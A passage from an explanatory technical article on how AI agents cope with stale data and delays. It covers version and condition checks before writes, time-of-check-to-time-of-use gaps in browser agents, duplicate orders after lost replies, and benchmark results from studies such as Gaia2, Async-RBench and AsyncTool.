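4. The service checks the version and places the order in one operation that no other change can interrupt. If the version is now 18, it rejects the order.
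5. After a rejection, the agent reads the new values and version number and plans again.

The method is "optimistic" because it lets everyone carry on and deals with conflicts only when they happen. The web's If-Match header and the condition expressions in Amazon's DynamoDB database both support it.

Each rejection delays the agent by another 90 seconds. As with the real alarms described earlier, the agent needs exp(rp) attempts on average, where r is the rate of changes and p is the thinking time.

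| Average time between changes | Chance that the reading is out of date | Average attempts | Average thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2% | 1.03 | 92 s |
| 10 minutes | 14% | 1.16 | 105 s |
| 1 minute | 78% | 4.5 | 6.7 min |
| 30 seconds | 95% | 20 | 30 min |

If the record changes every 10 minutes, full protection adds only 15 seconds on average. If it changes every 30 seconds, the agent would spend half an hour on one order. The agent might then do better to lock the record before thinking, so that nobody else can change it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locking when wasting a model call is worse than keeping other agents away from the record. A shop is unlikely to lock its stock while an agent thinks for 90 seconds about one customer's order, but ticket sellers do something similar when they hold seats during checkout.

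*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a compromise for agents that edit the same code. The system normally lets them all work and checks file versions when they save. If it rejects an edit, it briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work. It also sends that agent the current file, a list of what changed, and the names of any other files that have changed since the agent read them.

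### Which changes should block a write

A version check rejects the order after any change to the record, even if the shop only corrected a spelling mistake. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how much useful work this prevents. They used 16 operations, such as deleting an unused file or granting an approved role, and made harmful or harmless changes just before each write. The table compares three checks in PostgreSQL, a widely used database.

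| The write goes ahead only if | Blocked after a harmless change | Safely completed, all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record's version is the same | 80% | 38.1% |
| The conditions for the action still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three checks allowed an unsafe write in this test, while 45.5% of writes without a check were unsafe. The researchers chose the mix of changes and forced them to happen between the agent's read and its write, so these percentages don't predict how often a real service would block work or cause harm. The test does show that a version check can block a lot of safe work.

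The condition for the order could be that the price is at most $42 and at least one part is in stock. If the price falls to $39, the order goes through without another 90 seconds of thought. Shakey's executor likewise tested only the facts that the rest of its plan depended on.

The weakness of the condition check is that somebody has to list the conditions. The researchers also tested five dangers that their conditions left out, such as an expired approval, and the condition check missed all five every time. The version check caught three, because those dangers changed the record itself. The other two changed a different table, so they got past all three checks. In one, another job had started using the file that the agent was about to delete.

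Adding "no other job uses this file" to the conditions solved only part of that problem. If the other job was still registering its use when the deletion began, that use did not yet show up in the database, and the agent deleted the file. The deletion became safe when both the agent and the other job had to lock the file's record first, which raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. For an action that the agent can't undo, a designer might require both an unchanged version and a list of conditions, and accept some unnecessary replanning.

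The harness should record the version number rather than rely on the model to repeat it. When the check used the number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one in its input in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version. There were no unsafe writes when the check used the number the harness had recorded. The models' confidence separated safe proposals from unsafe ones only about as well as guessing, since it can't reflect a change made after the model's reading.

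What the model does after a rejection depends on the information the harness returns. In the next test, the change always made the action unsafe, so the agent should not have retried it.

| What the harness told the model | Tried the unsafe action again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a copy of the record that might be old | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
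| A condition failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

The four models in this test had roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may need less help. But including the failed condition in a message takes almost no effort.

### The gap between checking and acting

Security researchers call this problem "time of check to time of use". In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for it in 66 tasks that involve email, calendars, banking, travel and workplace chat. In 56 of them, the agent reads something and later acts as if it were still true. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found that it took an average of 6.51 seconds from screenshot to click, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

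If a relevant change happens every 10 minutes on average, the chance that one falls into a 6.51-second gap is about 1%. Over 50 clicks, the chance that at least one change falls into a gap rises to about 42%.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested what happens when a page changes after an agent reads it but before the agent acts. They gave ten open-source browser agents 14 tasks, five of them on real websites. In one task, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 when the agent looked and $700 by the time it clicked. All ten agents failed every task in which a price, stock level or similar value changed, and every task with something that expired, such as a one-time password.

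The agents differed only when the layout changed, for example because an advertisement pushed the correct button down the page. Seven agents clicked at screen coordinates and hit the wrong thing. The other three named the element to click, so they still found it after it moved. This fits Gat's advice to store information in a form that stays true for longer.

A warning in the prompt that pages may change made no difference. A small program prevented the failure in all 14 tasks by recording every relevant change to the page while the model was thinking and cancelling the action if there were any. It added less than 0.05 seconds per action. Browsers can't check a page and click on it in a single step, so a gap of about 0.13 seconds remained, down from about 10 seconds. In the order example, a gap that short would reduce the risk from one in seven to one in 4,600.

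Cancelling the action leaves the task unfinished. The program also reacts to harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, so on a busy page it might cancel nearly every action. If a one-time password expires before the model has finished thinking, the next password probably will too. The agent then needs a faster model for that step, or ordinary code that copies the password across.

Lilienthal and Hong found another way to shorten the gap between reading and writing. They combined the tools for the two steps, which cut the gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. The model can't think in between, so it has to state its decision beforehand, as in "order if the price is at most $42". Rewriting users' requests to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of such plans from 55 to 53.

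### Services without conditional writes

If a service does not accept conditions, the best substitute is usually for the agent to read again just before it writes. Some services offer something close to a condition, such as a maximum price on an order for shares. Others let the agent place a refundable hold on an item, check the details while nobody else can take it, and then pay.

The estimate of one in 4,600 assumes that changes are unrelated to the agent's timing. If a price drop prompts fifty agents to order at the same moment, the stock may well run out in the last 0.13 seconds. An attacker who controls the page could also try to time a change for that gap.

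A lost reply causes a different problem. If the agent sends its order and the connection times out, the shop may or may not have received it. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that an error message alone doesn't prove that nothing happened. Whether the agent can safely try again depends on the action. *CoAgent* (2026) distinguishes writes that do no harm when repeated, such as setting a delivery address, from those that do, such as a request that creates a new entry each time.

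A good service prevents duplicate orders by storing a unique number with each request and ignoring repeats. If the service doesn't do this, the agent can't fix the problem by keeping its own record, which shows only that it sent the order. The agent can check the order history, but a new order may take a while to appear there. For an expensive item, the agent should wait and check again, or ask a person, before placing a second order.

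### Gaia2: deadlines on a simulated phone

In the price example, the agent can think for as long as it likes, provided that it checks before writing. Other software tasks have deadlines. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone with twelve apps, including email, messages, a calendar and taxis. Messages arrive and events happen whether or not the agent is ready, and the time a model spends generating text counts on the phone's clock. In one task, the agent has to ask several colleagues who will order the taxi, then order it itself if nobody has replied after three minutes.

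The next table gives success rates in percent for some of the models. Execution tasks require many changes in the right order, but they have no special deadline. The overall score averages seven kinds of task.

| Model | Execution | Time-limited | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 69.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5, low | 52.7 | 2.3 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 31.9 | 5.2 | 18.2 |
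| Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking | 62.1 | 8.5 | 37.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 8.1 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 7.3 | 25.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 34.2 | 0.8 | 20.1 |
| Grok-4 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 5.8 | 7.4 |

More reasoning made GPT-5 better at execution but worse at meeting deadlines. To separate ability from speed, the researchers reran the time-limited tasks with a clock that did not count the model's generation time. GPT-5 at high effort then passed 34.4% of them, up from 0.0%, and Claude 4 Sonnet passed 26.7%, up from 8.1%. Delay therefore explains GPT-5's failure on about a third of these tasks, and it failed the rest even when generation time was not counted.

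Some of the remaining failures may come from the harness, which allowed only one action at a time, although a few tasks require several within a short period. Another possible remedy, which the study did not test, is to have ordinary code carry out the model's instructions on time. In the taxi task, the model could set a three-minute timer with an instruction to order the taxi unless somebody has replied.

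These models date from 2024 and 2025. The team's *Gaia2* slides for the 2026 ICLR conference still give GPT-5's 42% as the best overall score, and Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* accepts results from newer models. Newer models are stronger, but delay can still hurt their performance a lot when there are deadlines, as it did for GPT-6 Astra in the small games described earlier.

### Results that arrive while the agent works

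Many agents now hand parts of a job to subagents, which are copies of a model that work on their own and report back. The main agent can carry on in the meantime, but a report may then describe a situation that no longer exists. For example, one subagent may report that all tests pass just before another changes the code. The first report was correct when it was written, and nothing in it shows that it is now out of date.

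*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 tasks, such as repairing software or negotiating a purchase. In the batched version, the main agent received all its subagents' reports together, after they had all finished. In the asynchronous version, reports arrived one at a time while it worked. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed. The last column is a score from 0 to 100 for how well the agent responded to the most important report. An agent scored well if it changed the work that the report invalidated, kept the rest, avoided forbidden actions and repeated the necessary checks.

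| Agent | Completed, batched | Completed, asynchronous | Response score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.3 | 38.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.3 | 38.8 | 39.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.2 | 34.3 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.7 | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| GLM5.3 Flash | 25.5 | 20.8 | 33.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 21.3 | 18.7 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 19.7 | 17.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash High | 18.3 | 12.3 | 19.2 |
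| Average | 29.7 | 26.0 | 32.6 |

All nine agents did worse when reports arrived one at a time, and eight of them used more tokens. Several of the drops are small enough to be due to chance, but if the timing made no difference, the probability of all nine doing worse would be only about 1 in 512, or somewhat higher because they all worked on the same tasks. A designer may do better to wait and deliver the reports together, unless getting some of them early saves valuable time.

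The agents scored lowest when a report arrived twice (8.6 on average) or a subagent failed (12.2). A repeated report requires no action, and a failed subagent requires redoing only one part of the job. Runs in which the main agent stopped before the report arrived count as zero in these averages, so the averages don't show how much of the problem was unnecessary rework. Stopping too early was a problem in itself. In a scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still had one of the two sets of plans the answer required.

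The researchers also told three agents to rebuild the rest of their plan after every report. This raised their response scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and increased the number of model calls by 7.5 to 10.2%. It isn't clear whether the agents always followed the instruction. If they did, the result suggests that they had trouble working out which parts of their work a report affected, a problem that replanning alone doesn't solve. Version numbers might help here too. If each report included the version of the code it describes, the harness could mark "all tests pass" as out of date as soon as the code changed.

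### Using the wait

A search, a test run or a large download can take minutes, and an agent with several jobs could work on another one while it waits. Suppose one job needs three tool calls in a row and another needs two. For each call, the model spends 5 seconds deciding what to do, and the tool then takes 30 seconds to run. Doing one job after the other takes 175 seconds. If the agent works on the second job while it waits for results in the first, both are done in 105 seconds.

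*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this. It combined two or three independent jobs into each of 712 tasks and delayed the tools' results. The best of the 19 models, GPT-4.1, completed every job in 38.1% of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 32.4%, GPT-4o 31.7%, GPT-5 31.3% and DeepSeek-V3.1 28.9%, while the smallest models mostly stayed below 11%.

GPT-4.1 completed 67% of the individual jobs. If jobs failed independently, it would complete both jobs in a pair 45% of the time and all jobs in a set of three 30% of the time, so much of the low score comes from counting a task as complete only when every job in it succeeds. But the same models did worse with delayed results than with immediate ones, so the delay itself lowered performance somewhat.

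The weaker models' typical mistake was to continue a job before the result it depended on had arrived, sometimes using an invented value instead. Frequent switching between jobs did not prevent this, and some models that switched often still scored poorly. A harness could prevent many of these mistakes by refusing any call that needs a pending result. AsyncLLM, described earlier, overlaps thinking and acting inside one model but would need the same rule.

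### Where the robot methods apply

Testing a plan's conditions just before acting works even better in software than on a robot, because the values are exact and a service with conditional writes can check them at the moment of the write. A robot can check that the floor is clear before it steps, but someone may put a box there before its foot lands.

Replanning at regular intervals matters less, because an old plan does no damage between writes. It is still useful for long jobs, where a late check would waste a lot of work. For example, a coding agent that spends three hours on a feature should check occasionally whether a colleague has already built it. Many services can also notify the agent of a change, and it can use the notification as an event trigger for replanning.

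A fast actor is often unnecessary, because a shop doesn't need to be controlled while the agent thinks. Doing nothing is usually safe, except when there is a deadline or the agent has left something half finished. Forecasting is also less useful, because the agent can't predict random price jumps the way a robot can predict the path of a ball. The agent can instead prepare for both outcomes with an order such as "buy at up to $42, otherwise use the second supplier".

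Delayed feedback causes the same problem for software agents as it does for robots. Suppose an agent has to keep 100 parts on a shelf that now holds 40, and deliveries take three days. Each morning it checks the shelf and orders whatever is missing. On the first three mornings it sees 40 parts and orders 60, so the shelf ends up with 220. The drifting robot swung past its line for the same reason, and the same correction works here. If the agent counts the parts already on their way as well as those on the shelf, it orders 60 only once.
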